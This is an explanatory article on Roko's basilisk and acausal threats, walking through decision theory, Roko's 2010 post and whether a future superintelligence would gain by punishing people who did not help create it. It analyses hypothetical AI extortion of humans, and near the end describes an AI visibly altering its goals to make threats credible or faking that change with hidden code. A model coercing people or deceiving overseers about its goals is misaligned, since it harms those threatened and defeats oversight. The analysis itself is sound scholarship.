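# Acausal threats from superintelligent AI: Roko's basilisk and the conditions under which it would work

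## What is an acausal threat?

An acausal threat is a threat that its target learns of only by predicting the party behind it. The threatener sends no message, and the two may live centuries apart. The target predicts what the threatener would demand and how it would respond to a refusal, then acts on that prediction. Writers also call this acausal blackmail or acausal extortion. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks) would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. It first appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, whose users broadly rejected it.

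The idea of an acausal threat comes from decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Decision theorists have argued for half a century over whether a choice can matter only through what it causes, or also through what it reveals about other people's choices. Understanding acausal threats requires some grasp of this debate. This section starts with an ordinary spoken threat, then uses two small puzzles about money to explain the debate.

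### An ordinary threat

Tobias Baumann, who studies how conflicts between powerful agents could go wrong, gives a simple example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice also has a button that would wipe out everything Bob has, but pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

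| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Alice has attached a demand to a harm that would cost her money to carry out. This cost makes threats puzzling, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button loses Alice $500 without getting her the $1,000. The threat therefore works on Bob only if he believes Alice will do something she will have no reason to do when the time comes. To convince him, she needs some form of commitment. In repeated dealings, a reputation can provide it, because carrying out one threat makes the next more believable. A threatener can also commit by carrying out part of the harm in advance.

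Refusing costs Bob, on average, $10,000 multiplied by the probability that Alice presses, so paying $1,000 is cheaper if he thinks that probability is above 10%. If Alice really has bound herself to press after a refusal, she gains $1,000 when Bob pays and loses $500 when he refuses, so she comes out ahead on average if people like Bob pay more than one time in three.

Threats resemble trade in that one side hands something over and both end up better off than in the worst case. Baumann separates them by a "default option", roughly what each party would do if it were looking after its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default. Extortion threatens the target with an outcome worse than the default. After paying to avoid that outcome, Bob is $1,000 poorer than if Alice had never owned a button. Baumann admits that the default is vague. By this test, a law that punishes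 people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion, though most people have reason to want such a law.

### Newcomb's problem

A threat depends largely on what each side predicts the other will do. Alice will not threaten Bob if she expects him to refuse, and Bob will not give in if he expects her to back down. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how prediction affects a choice when there is no threat.

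*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has already made her prediction and left.

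| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose physical effects are best. The money is already in box B or it is not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, taking only that box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the causal theorist takes both. The predictor will usually have predicted this and left box B empty, so the causal theorist usually gets $1,000.

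Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would give her the best news about her situation. If she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she takes both boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty, and the expected value falls to $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

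Logical decision theories are a newer family that includes timeless decision theory, proposed by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky; updateless decision theory, proposed by the cryptographer Wei Dai; and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out with Nate Soares. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the rule these theories share as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

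The argument for that rule starts with the predictor, which needs an accurate model of how the agent decides in order to predict her well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and both add 6,288 and 1,048, both will display 7,336, although neither affects the other. An agent who sees her decision this way considers what would happen if the procedure she is now running gave a different answer. She does not hold the prediction fixed, because the predictor's model would give that different answer too. If the procedure gives "one box", box B is almost certainly full, so she takes one box.

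Here the logical theorist agrees with the evidential theorist, but they disagree when a correlation does not come from one agent modelling another. The standard example is an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the usual reading of EDT, an evidential theorist should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT reply that the urge to smoke already provides this evidence, so smoking adds none. A logical theorist who enjoys smoking would smoke, because the lesion does not contain a model of her decision and its presence does not depend on what her reasoning concludes.

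### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The second puzzle replaces the predictor with another player. In a prisoner's dilemma two people each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that LessWrong contributors use in explaining the background to Roko's argument, the first player receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | $10 | $0 |
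| First player defects | $15 | $1 |

The other player faces the same table. Now suppose the two players are exact copies of each other, in the same situation, and both know it.

The causal theorist defects because defecting earns her more whatever her copy does. She gets $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if it defects. Her copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each receives $1.

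An evidential theorist treats her own move as practically conclusive evidence of the copy's move. She expects $10 if she cooperates and $1 if she defects, so she cooperates. The logical theorist also cooperates, because she reasons that one procedure is running in two places and that she is determining its output in both. For her, the $15 and $0 outcomes are impossible.

The copy need not be exact for this to work, but it has to be fairly close. If the chance that the two players make the same move is *r*, an evidential theorist expects $10 × *r* from cooperating and $15 × (1 − *r*) + $1 × *r* from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when *r* is above 62.5%. The required accuracy depends on the stakes, and it is much lower in Newcomb's problem, where the prize for a correct prediction is far larger than the guaranteed $1,000.

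### A live dispute

Philosophers have not settled which of these theories is right. The obvious argument against CDT is that people who take one box end up rich. Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem happens to reward irrationality, and that someone who takes one box still gives up $1,000. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, describes cooperation with one's psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it indicates a good outcome but does not cause it. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, says it is standard lore in the field that people would sometimes do better by being irrational.

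Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can rig a problem to favour a silly theory, for example with a predictor who rewards only those who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because she pays for a predicted act, whatever reasoning led to it. Anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Causal theorists think this misses the point, because the choice can't affect whether the million is already in the box.

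Philosophers lean towards the causal answer, taking both boxes, but are far from unanimous. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that included the question. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer. A further 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. In *2020 PhilPapers survey results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists took both boxes and 21% took one. A vote for one box could come from an evidential theorist as easily as from a logical one. The votes also record what philosophers think is rational, which is weak evidence about how any future machine would reason.

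### Acts and policies

Part of the disagreement is over whether a person chooses an act or a policy. An act is a single choice made on the spot, with whatever the person knows by then, while a policy is a rule fixed in advance for all situations.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the difference with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has filled the second if and only if she expected the agent to take it alone on seeing the money inside. If the agent sees the million, the act of taking both boxes is better by $1,000. CDT and EDT now agree on this, because the agent can already see what is in the box and the choice provides no further evidence about it. But "take both when the million is there" is a poor policy, because people who follow it hardly ever see the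 million. Functional decision theory assesses the policy as though the agent had not yet looked, so it advises leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see the million. Many people find this advice hard to accept.

Causal theorists can partly reach the same result. Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take only one box, because a disposition acquired early enough causes the predictor to fill that box. On this view, taking one box is still an irrational act, even when it was rational to acquire the disposition.

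The best act and the best policy also differ in the story of Alice and Bob. Pressing the button after Bob refuses leaves Alice worse off, but a policy of always pressing it after a refusal may benefit her if others can foresee it. Once threatened, Bob may do better by paying, but a policy of never paying may serve him better overall because Alice gains nothing by threatening someone she expects to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow functional decision theory resist blackmail.

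### Influence, trade and threats without contact

Acausal influence is the link that evidential and logical decision theorists take into account when one party's choice bears on another's through prediction or similarity, with no signal or physical effect passing between them. No one in this debate needs to claim that the influence travels back in time. Yudkowsky, in a 2014 comment on the basilisk that LessWrong reproduces, says that "the future cannot be the cause of the past". In Newcomb's problem, the money does not appear or vanish when the agent chooses. Her way of thinking existed before the predictor studied it, and it led first to the prediction and later to the choice, so every cause comes before its effect. The dispute is only over whether an agent who is still deciding may count the match between prediction and choice as a reason.

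If two such parties can each do something the other wants, they might cooperate without ever meeting. This is acausal trade, which the EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls a "speculative" form of cooperation. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* gives a toy example in which one agent values time above all and another values space. Either agent might end up somewhere rich in the resource that only the other can use well. Before they know where they will be, both do best by adopting a policy of serving the other's goal if this happens, provided that each can predict that the other has adopted the same policy.

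The conditions for an acausal threat are hard to meet. Each party must think it likely enough that the other exists, and must be able to predict the other well. The weaker party must also have something the stronger one wants enough to make the threat worthwhile. Backing out at the last moment does not help, because a good enough predictor would have foreseen it. The definition does not require the two to exist at the same time, so one may lie in the other's future.

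An acausal threat has the same structure, with a harm in place of the benefit. LessWrong contributors describe a simple version with an earlier agent and a later one. The later agent's program treats the earlier agent's wishes well if she left it a large sum of money, and badly if she did not. The earlier agent somehow has an exact copy of that program and is certain that someone will one day run it. She can read the demand and the penalty in the code, so she seems to be threatened by something that does not yet exist. This target has to work out alone what Alice told Bob in a sentence, including who the threatener is, what it wants and whether it would carry out the harm.

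Only the later agent needs an unusual decision theory. The earlier agent's choice is almost ordinary, since leaving money now may well cause better treatment later, and a causal theorist can weigh that like any other consequence. By the time the later agent acts, the earlier agent has either paid or not. If the later agent follows CDT, it will not spend resources on punishment, because punishing anyone then cannot bring in more money. The earlier agent, who can read the later agent's program, would foresee this and could keep her money.

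## What did Roko argue in 2010, and what does the argument assume?

In a post of 23 July 2010, Roko Mijic, then a prolific contributor to LessWrong, described a threat of this kind on a much larger scale. The earlier agents in his scenario are charitable donors, and the later agent is a benevolent superintelligence they hope to bring about.

Roko had published a companion piece the day before. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed article, describes both posts. The first was about a problem facing people who believed that preventing human extinction mattered more than anything else. They wanted to give all they could to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), without feeling guilty about neglecting their families. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money.

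The second post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", offered these donors a way out, but it also raised "the ominous possibility" that even a "positive singularity" could go badly for some of them. By that term Roko meant an explosive growth in machine intelligence that turns out well for humanity and leaves a single superintelligent AI in charge. That AI, he wrote, "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and had not given "100% of their disposable incomes" to the cause. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely.

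Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored existential risk, while the AI punished many of those who had been trying to help, "say, the least generous half". The threat is meant to raise money, and someone who has never thought about existential risk can't foresee the punishment, so a policy of punishing her would bring in nothing.

A donor who noticed the danger might decide to give more. Roko thought this could put her at greater risk, because an AI looking for people to influence would be "even more likely to want to punish" someone who thinks that way. He called the arrangement unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

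Roko proposed to get out of this by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so some counterpart of the donor wins and donates the money. Roko thought this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was doing this himself, he answered "sure".

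### Why a benevolent AI would punish anyone

The AI in the post was one that Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004, with "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) as its goal. Nobody can write out a complete list of human values for a machine to follow, and the values people hold today may be mistaken. So under CEV, the designers would have the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act on the wishes that agreed. Yudkowsky soon called the proposal obsolete, and it never became a working algorithm. But people around the institute were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for "Friendly AI", their term for an AI that preserves what humans value.

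Roko's argument that such an AI might punish people depended on adding up harms and benefits across everyone. By RationalWiki's calculation, more than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence could perhaps save most of them. On that basis, threats that brought it into existence a year sooner could save about 55 million lives, and the suffering of a few donors might seem small by comparison. Roko also needed the AI to care about its acausal influence on people who lived before it. He was fairly cautious, writing only that this was what CEV "might do if it were an acausal decision-maker".

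Roko concluded that nobody should build this AI. In the comments he proposed changing the plan from CEV "to something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work or donate to reduce existential risks. When another commenter said that such threats were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than to raise money for it, Roko agreed and said he was on the mob's side.

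Roko argued that an AI designed in a certain way would punish people who had tried to help, and that this was a reason to choose a different design. Many later accounts keep the first claim but reverse the conclusion, saying that everyone should hurry to help the AI. Even RationalWiki, which quotes his proposal to drop CEV, introduces the basilisk as an idea that pushes people to fund the technology.

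### The earlier and the later agent

The decision theory in the argument is easier to follow with only two agents, a later program that rewards or punishes and an earlier agent who has a copy of its code. If she cares more about avoiding the penalty than about keeping the money, she pays. The program doesn't need to send her anything, because by working through its code she has in effect run it in advance.

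A program that followed CDT would have no reason to punish her, but one that followed a logical decision theory would regard its decision as the output of a calculation that happens twice, first when she works through the code and again when the program runs. If the output is "punish her for not paying", she has already read that answer and probably paid. The program might therefore do better with a policy of punishing her if she doesn't pay, much as a player facing an exact copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma does better by cooperating.

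Hardly any of this applies neatly to the donors. A donor in 2010 had only a loose description of a goal that some future AI might have, not source code she could read. She could not be certain that the AI would ever exist, and its existence was supposed to depend partly on donations like hers. She was also one of many donors, so her gift would matter little to the AI. The program in the model can affect something the earlier agent cares about, but a donor might die long before anyone built the AI.

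Roko thought that people who had considered his argument came closest to the position of the earlier agent, because they had the best chance of simulating the AI's code in their heads, so he expected the AI to single them out. The argument is called a basilisk after the images in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" that kill whoever sees them, because just understanding it supposedly put people at risk.

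### How the story changed

Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, and most people know the argument from retellings. IFLScience quotes Roko's sentence about donors, then extends the threat to anyone who knew about the future AI and failed to do what they could to create it. The Conversation describes an all-powerful AI that might punish us if we do not help create it. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, an engineer joins an AI project because he thinks all-powerful machines are inevitable and will punish people who did not help them.

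In these popular versions, the AI can be of almost any kind, and knowing about it is enough to make someone a target. People are also expected to help create the AI, whereas Roko's donors supported an institute that regarded most ways of building a superintelligence as a danger to humanity. Helping to create any AI at all would be close to the opposite of what those donors were paying for.

Other retellings keep the AI benevolent and emphasise copies of people. In Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a benevolent future AI coerces people into building it by threatening to punish clones of them. According to the reasoning in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a perfect copy of someone's mind would essentially be that person, so making one would amount to bringing them back to life.

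In still other versions, the AI is not benevolent. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong contributor, reduced the idea to a deliberately silly case, which RationalWiki reproduces. An unfriendly AI called Egbert will mistreat puppies unless Tom Carmody of New York buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Tom and Egbert never meet and may not even live in the same universe. Egbert chooses to simulate a person who happens to imagine an AI just like Egbert, and Tom takes his own daydream of such an AI seriously enough to buy the books. Tom's purchase does not help bring Egbert into existence, and the harm would not fall on Tom.

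### Five conditions

Freethought Blogs identifies at least four premises in the argument that are nearly unique to the LessWrong community. RationalWiki lists about a dozen assumptions, though some matter only to particular versions, such as the assumption that events in a disconnected universe are worth worrying about. If someone does build a superintelligence, whether the threat works depends on five assumptions.

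1. The AI does better by a policy of punishing. Judged by its own goals, the extra help that the policy brings in must be worth more than the cost of carrying out the punishment on those who refuse. For a benevolent AI, that cost includes the suffering of the people it punishes. The AI must also stick to the policy after the help has come or failed to come, so it needs either a decision theory that recommends this or some other way of binding itself.

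2. People's expectations track its real policy. Tracking is the degree to which the target's expectations would differ if the threatener's real policy were different. Suppose a donor would be just as worried about an AI that was never going to punish her. The AI would then get the same donation whatever its policy was, and leaving her alone would be cheaper. In the two-agent model the tracking is perfect, because the earlier agent reads the code.

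3. Giving in is the target's best response. What she gives up must cost her less than the harm multiplied by the amount by which giving in lowers its probability. Bob, facing Alice and her button, had to make roughly this comparison. But a target who has only predicted a threat can also ask which policy would serve her best, since a threatener gains nothing by threatening someone who predictably refuses. People sometimes give in out of fear, without good reason, so a threat could influence someone even if this condition failed.

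4. This AI's demand stands out from those of rival possible AIs. Another superintelligence might punish people for doing exactly what this one wants. If the two are about equally likely and the punishments equally bad, obeying the first gains the target nothing, because it exposes her to the second. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, faces the same difficulty when there are many possible gods.

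5. The punishment reaches the person threatened. An AI could reach someone who is still alive when it arrives. Roko's paragraph about donors allows this reading, since it describes the future lives of people who were alive in 2010. According to RationalWiki, though, the post also had the AI simulate people, first to predict their behaviour and then to punish the simulation. A person who has died could then be a target only if the AI could make a close enough copy of her, and she would have to regard what happened to the copy as happening to her.

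There is another argument for the fifth condition, which Roko did not use. In a LessWrong post of February 2010, Stuart Armstrong described an AI that creates many copies of the person it is talking to, so that she cannot be sure she is not one of them. If the argument is sound, she has a selfish reason to worry about the copies even if she does not think a copy of her would *be* her.

The versions of the basilisk rely on these conditions to different degrees:

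| Version | Who threatens whom | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-agent model | A program with known code threatens one reader of that code | The set-up grants 2, 4 and 5, leaving 1 and 3 |
| Roko's post | An AI based on CEV threatens donors who knew of existential risks | All five |
| Popular version | Almost any superintelligence threatens anyone who has heard of it | All five |
| Popular version without benevolence | An AI indifferent or hostile to people threatens anyone who has heard of it | All five |
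| Porter's Egbert | An unfriendly AI threatens to harm animals the target cares about | 1 to 4 |

Benevolence makes the first condition harder to meet, because a benevolent AI has a moral reason not to punish, while an indifferent AI would only have to consider the resources involved. Roko's version comes closer to meeting the fourth condition than the popular one. It concerned a particular design that a real organisation was discussing, which gave a donor at least some reason, absent from the popular version, to think about that AI rather than another.

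An AI that punished people out of revenge would not need either of the first two conditions, because it would not be trying to influence anyone. RationalWiki gives the example of AM, the computer in a Harlan Ellison story, which blames humanity for its own miserable existence. Such an AI would not be making an acausal threat, and anyone who expected it would have reason to hinder its creation, since helping would not protect them.

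### Which condition critics reject

Most people who have analysed the argument reject it, but they dispute different conditions. Commenters on LessWrong in 2010 mostly denied the first, arguing that an AI that already existed would see punishment as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky has disputed several. He thinks that no AI based on CEV would punish people this way, that nobody on Earth knows enough to put themselves in the earlier agent's position, and that rational agents ignore blackmail. In 2020, Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and accepted the objection about rival AIs, which means rejecting the fourth condition. RationalWiki argues that the fifth fails for anyone who does not think a simulation of them would be them.

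One exception was Michael Anissimov, formerly the institute's advocacy director, who told fellow members of a political movement in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. Roko was also still worried a few months after his post. He wrote that the ideas behind it had a small chance of doing a person great harm, but "not a very small one". He put the chance at about 1 in 500 and did not show how he arrived at that number.

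RationalWiki also notes that each condition added to an argument lowers the probability that all of them hold. If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the probability that all were true would be only about 3%. But they are not independent, because the AI gains from a policy of punishing only if people can predict that policy and give in because of it. The first condition is therefore likely to fail if the second or third does.

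## Would a superintelligence gain anything by carrying out the punishment?

The most common objection to Roko's argument is that the punishment would come too late. By the time the AI exists, each potential donor has either given her money or kept it, and nothing the AI does can change that. Punishing her would use resources and gain the AI nothing. Yudkowsky called this "the most blatant obstacle" in his 2014 comment.

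Alice has the same problem with her button once Bob has refused to pay. Yet people and governments make threats they would have no reason to carry out, and sometimes the threats work. Long before Roko's post, economists and philosophers were arguing about whether it can be rational to carry out such a threat.

### Threats that have already failed

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten published a puzzle he called the chain-store paradox. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If she stays out, the chain earns 5 and she earns 1. If she opens and the chain shares the market with her, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war instead, neither earns anything.

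The chain would like to frighten competitors off by threatening price wars. But in the twentieth town, a war would cost it 2 and there would be no later competitor to deter, so it will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a war in the nineteenth town would not deter the last competitor, and the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor opens a shop and the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic, but he said he would fight in the early towns anyway if he were in the chain's place, and would expect to do better.

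Fighting early would work by giving the chain a reputation. A superintelligence cannot build a reputation with donors who have already made their decisions, but it might want one with others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI expecting to meet its equals elsewhere in the universe might use its treatment of life on Earth to signal its values to them. An AI that punished people for this reason would be trying to influence AIs it might meet later, regardless of what donors had predicted. A record of harming weaker parties might also put those AIs off.

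Nuclear deterrence is a harder case, because a country that has suffered an all-out attack may have no later rounds to think about. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent such an attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people.

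Kavka argues that the nation is still right to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention will very likely prevent the attack, and if it does, nobody gets hurt. So it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. He calls deterrent intentions "self-stultifying" because a successful one prevents the situation in which it would be carried out.

Philosophers disagree about what the nation should do if deterrence fails. David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that if it was rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is rational to act on it, and that nobody can consistently accept deterrence while rejecting the acts it requires. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly argues that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate ethical justification.

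David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), sides with Kavka. He sees nothing inconsistent in approving of someone forming an intention to retaliate and condemning the later retaliation, because they are different acts. He accepts the unhappy consequence that doing the right thing may cause someone to do the wrong thing later.

Gauthier's reasoning is easier to accept when it concerns cooperation. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better harvesting together than working alone. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help he has no selfish reason to return it. His neighbour can see this, so she refuses to help unless he can sincerely promise to help her in return.

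The farmer cannot sincerely promise something he already knows he will have good reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. The best course open to him is to promise sincerely and then keep the promise, and this gives him a reason to keep his word when the time comes.

By then Gauthier no longer applied the theory to threats. A farmer who keeps his promise is still better off than if he had harvested alone. But if Alice presses the button after Bob refuses, she ends up with $9,500, less than the $10,000 she would have had if she had never threatened him.

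In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) rejects the more general idea that acting on a useful disposition must be rational. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to harm a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing this, realises that threats will no longer work. Taking the drug was rational. While under its influence, the man also burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view this too would be rational, since it results from a state that was useful to be in, but Parfit finds that hard to believe.

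He suggests that Gauthier could avoid some of these difficulties by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it does some good. A superintelligence's disposition to punish past donors would fail this test, because any good it did by encouraging donations would have ended before the AI existed.

Unlike the AI, Alice and the nuclear power exist when their threats are supposed to work, so they can form an intention and let the other side see it. A donor in 2010 cannot observe the AI, so its intentions can affect her decision only if she predicts them. A different way of choosing could matter here, because even if Lewis and Parfit are right that carrying out a failed threat is irrational, someone might still build an AI that chooses policies and follows them to the end.

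### When a policy of punishing would pay

An AI that chooses policies would compare how well its goals would be met under a policy of punishing people and under one of leaving them alone, rather than start with what it could gain from punishing a donor now.

Let *p*₀ be the probability that someone builds the AI if its policy is to leave people alone, and *p*₁ the probability if its policy is to punish those who refused to help. Let *V* be the value to the AI of existing, and *C* the expected cost of the punishment. Without the policy, the AI can expect *p*₀ × *V*. With the policy, it can expect *p*₁ × (*V* − *C*), because it bears the cost only if it exists. The policy of punishing is better if

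(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *p*₁ × *C*.

The left side is the benefit of being more likely to exist, and the right side is the expected cost of punishing.

Suppose that existing is worth 1,000 to the AI, punishing costs 1, and the AI has a 50% chance of existing without the policy. Leaving people alone is then worth 500. Punishing is worth 999 × *p*₁, which exceeds 500 once *p*₁ is above about 50.05%. An increase of 0.05 percentage points is enough. The required increase grows with the cost:

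| Cost of punishing, if existing is worth 1,000 | Increase needed from a 50% chance of existing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 100 | 5.6 percentage points |

If a superintelligence controlled the resources of a whole planet, punishing some people might use much less than a thousandth of what it valued. Punishment would also take fewer resources as more people gave in to the threat, and if everyone gave in there would be nobody to punish. The AI could use even less by punishing only a few people chosen at random, although each person would then have less to fear.

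The objection that punishment wastes resources is therefore weak if the AI chooses policies. But if the policy does not change the probability that someone builds the AI, then *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the left side of the inequality is zero, so punishment is a mistake if it uses any resources at all.

The policy could also make the AI less likely to exist. Some people who expected punishment might help to build it, while others, like Roko, might argue for a different design or try to stop it. If this opposition outweighed the extra donations, *p*₁ would be lower than *p*₀, and the AI would do better to leave people alone even if punishing them required no resources.

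### Being believed without punishing

The inequality compares an AI that punishes with one that does not. It doesn't show why people's expectations should differ between the two cases. Suppose that if people expect punishment, they help enough to raise the AI's chance of existing from 50% to 51%. With the same value and cost as before, the AI's expected results are:

| | People expect punishment | People expect no punishment |
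|---|---|---|
| AI punishes | 509.49 | 499.50 |
| AI does not punish | 510.00 | 500.00 |

The AI does best if people expect it to punish them and it never does. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that an AI able to influence people this way "would much prefer to have you believe that it is blackmailing you" without using any resources to punish them. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player persuades the other that she will cooperate only if he does, then defects once he has cooperated.

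The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Whatever people expect, the AI does slightly better by not punishing, just as taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done. An AI that follows CDT would therefore not punish. One that follows a logical decision theory might punish, but only if people's expectations depend on its real policy. In that case its options would be 509.49 and 500, because it could not get 510.

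The dependence need not be perfect. With these numbers, the policy benefits the AI if people are about 5 percentage points more likely to expect punishment from an AI that would punish them than from one that wouldn't. If fear of punishment raises the AI's chance of existing by only a tenth of a percentage point, the gap has to be about 50 percentage points. If fear raises that chance by only a hundredth of a point, the policy leaves the AI worse off even if people predict its behavior perfectly, because the most it can gain is less than what it gives up by punishing.

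Kavka thinks bluffing is generally a promising alternative to a real threat, but it can fail when the threatener is a poor liar, is a group that has to make decisions collectively, or faces a shrewd opponent who knows it well. In his nuclear example, spies could expose the bluff, but nobody can spy on a superintelligence that does not exist yet. The superintelligence also doesn't have to lie, because people who worry about Roko's argument became frightened without any message from it.

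Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might be able to rule out bluffing if both badly wanted to cooperate. A person who worked hard to rule out bluffing with a potential blackmailer, and succeeded, would give it a reason to carry out its threat, and Yudkowsky could not see why anyone would try.

### Would an AI care about its influence on the past?

An AI built to follow causal decision theory (CDT) would ignore any link between its present choice and the events in the inequality that came before its creation, including the donations. It might still change how it makes decisions, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at this.

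Miller and colleagues describe how changing its own goals could help an AI threaten people around it. In their example, an AI threatens to punish a person if she treats it badly, and she ignores the threat because carrying it out would only waste the AI's resources. The AI could make the threat credible by visibly altering its goals so that it would be very unhappy to break its word. Miller and colleagues quote AI researcher Steve Omohundro's earlier suggestion that an AI might add a desire for revenge "even if it is costly".

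They give three conditions under which an AI would probably want to make a change like this. It must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its goals. They add that faking the change would serve the old goals better still, perhaps with hidden code that later restores them. A superintelligence that wanted to influence donors in 2010 could not show them a change it made decades later. If it had already become the most powerful agent, it would also have little reason to care how people treated it.

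Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reach a more general result about agents that start out following CDT. They consider an agent that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. The agent knows that the copy will inherit any changes it makes to itself before the copying, so it does best by rewriting itself to cooperate.

If the agent waits until after the copying, CDT no longer recommends that it rewrite itself, because the copy is now a separate machine that the agent's choices cannot affect. Both machines then defect. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that begins with CDT would change itself to do well in problems of this kind that start after the change, but would go on doing badly in those that had started earlier.

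This strengthens the objection that punishment would waste resources. An AI that began with CDT might rewrite itself to keep promises and carry out threats in later dealings, because other agents could study its new program and respond to it. But the donors made their predictions before the AI existed, so CDT would give it no reason to extend the change to them.

Designers might not start with CDT, though. Soares and Fallenstein consider its neglect of earlier predictions a defect, because anyone who obtained a copy of an agent's original code could use it to exploit the agent later. They look for a theory without this weakness, in which an agent chooses a policy and considers every place where its decision procedure runs or someone predicts its output. They say the idea of choosing policies follows Gauthier's work, which connects the debate over nuclear deterrence to the decision theories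 behind Roko's argument. An AI built this way from the start would have no special reason to ignore predictions people made before it existed.

EDT alone would probably not lead a superintelligence to punish a donor. By the time it decides, the AI already knows that it exists, and it may know how much she gave. If it knows both, its choice gives it no new evidence about either. It is like the agent who can already see the million dollars in the box. To punish her in order to influence her donation, the AI would have to choose as though it did not yet know whether it existed.

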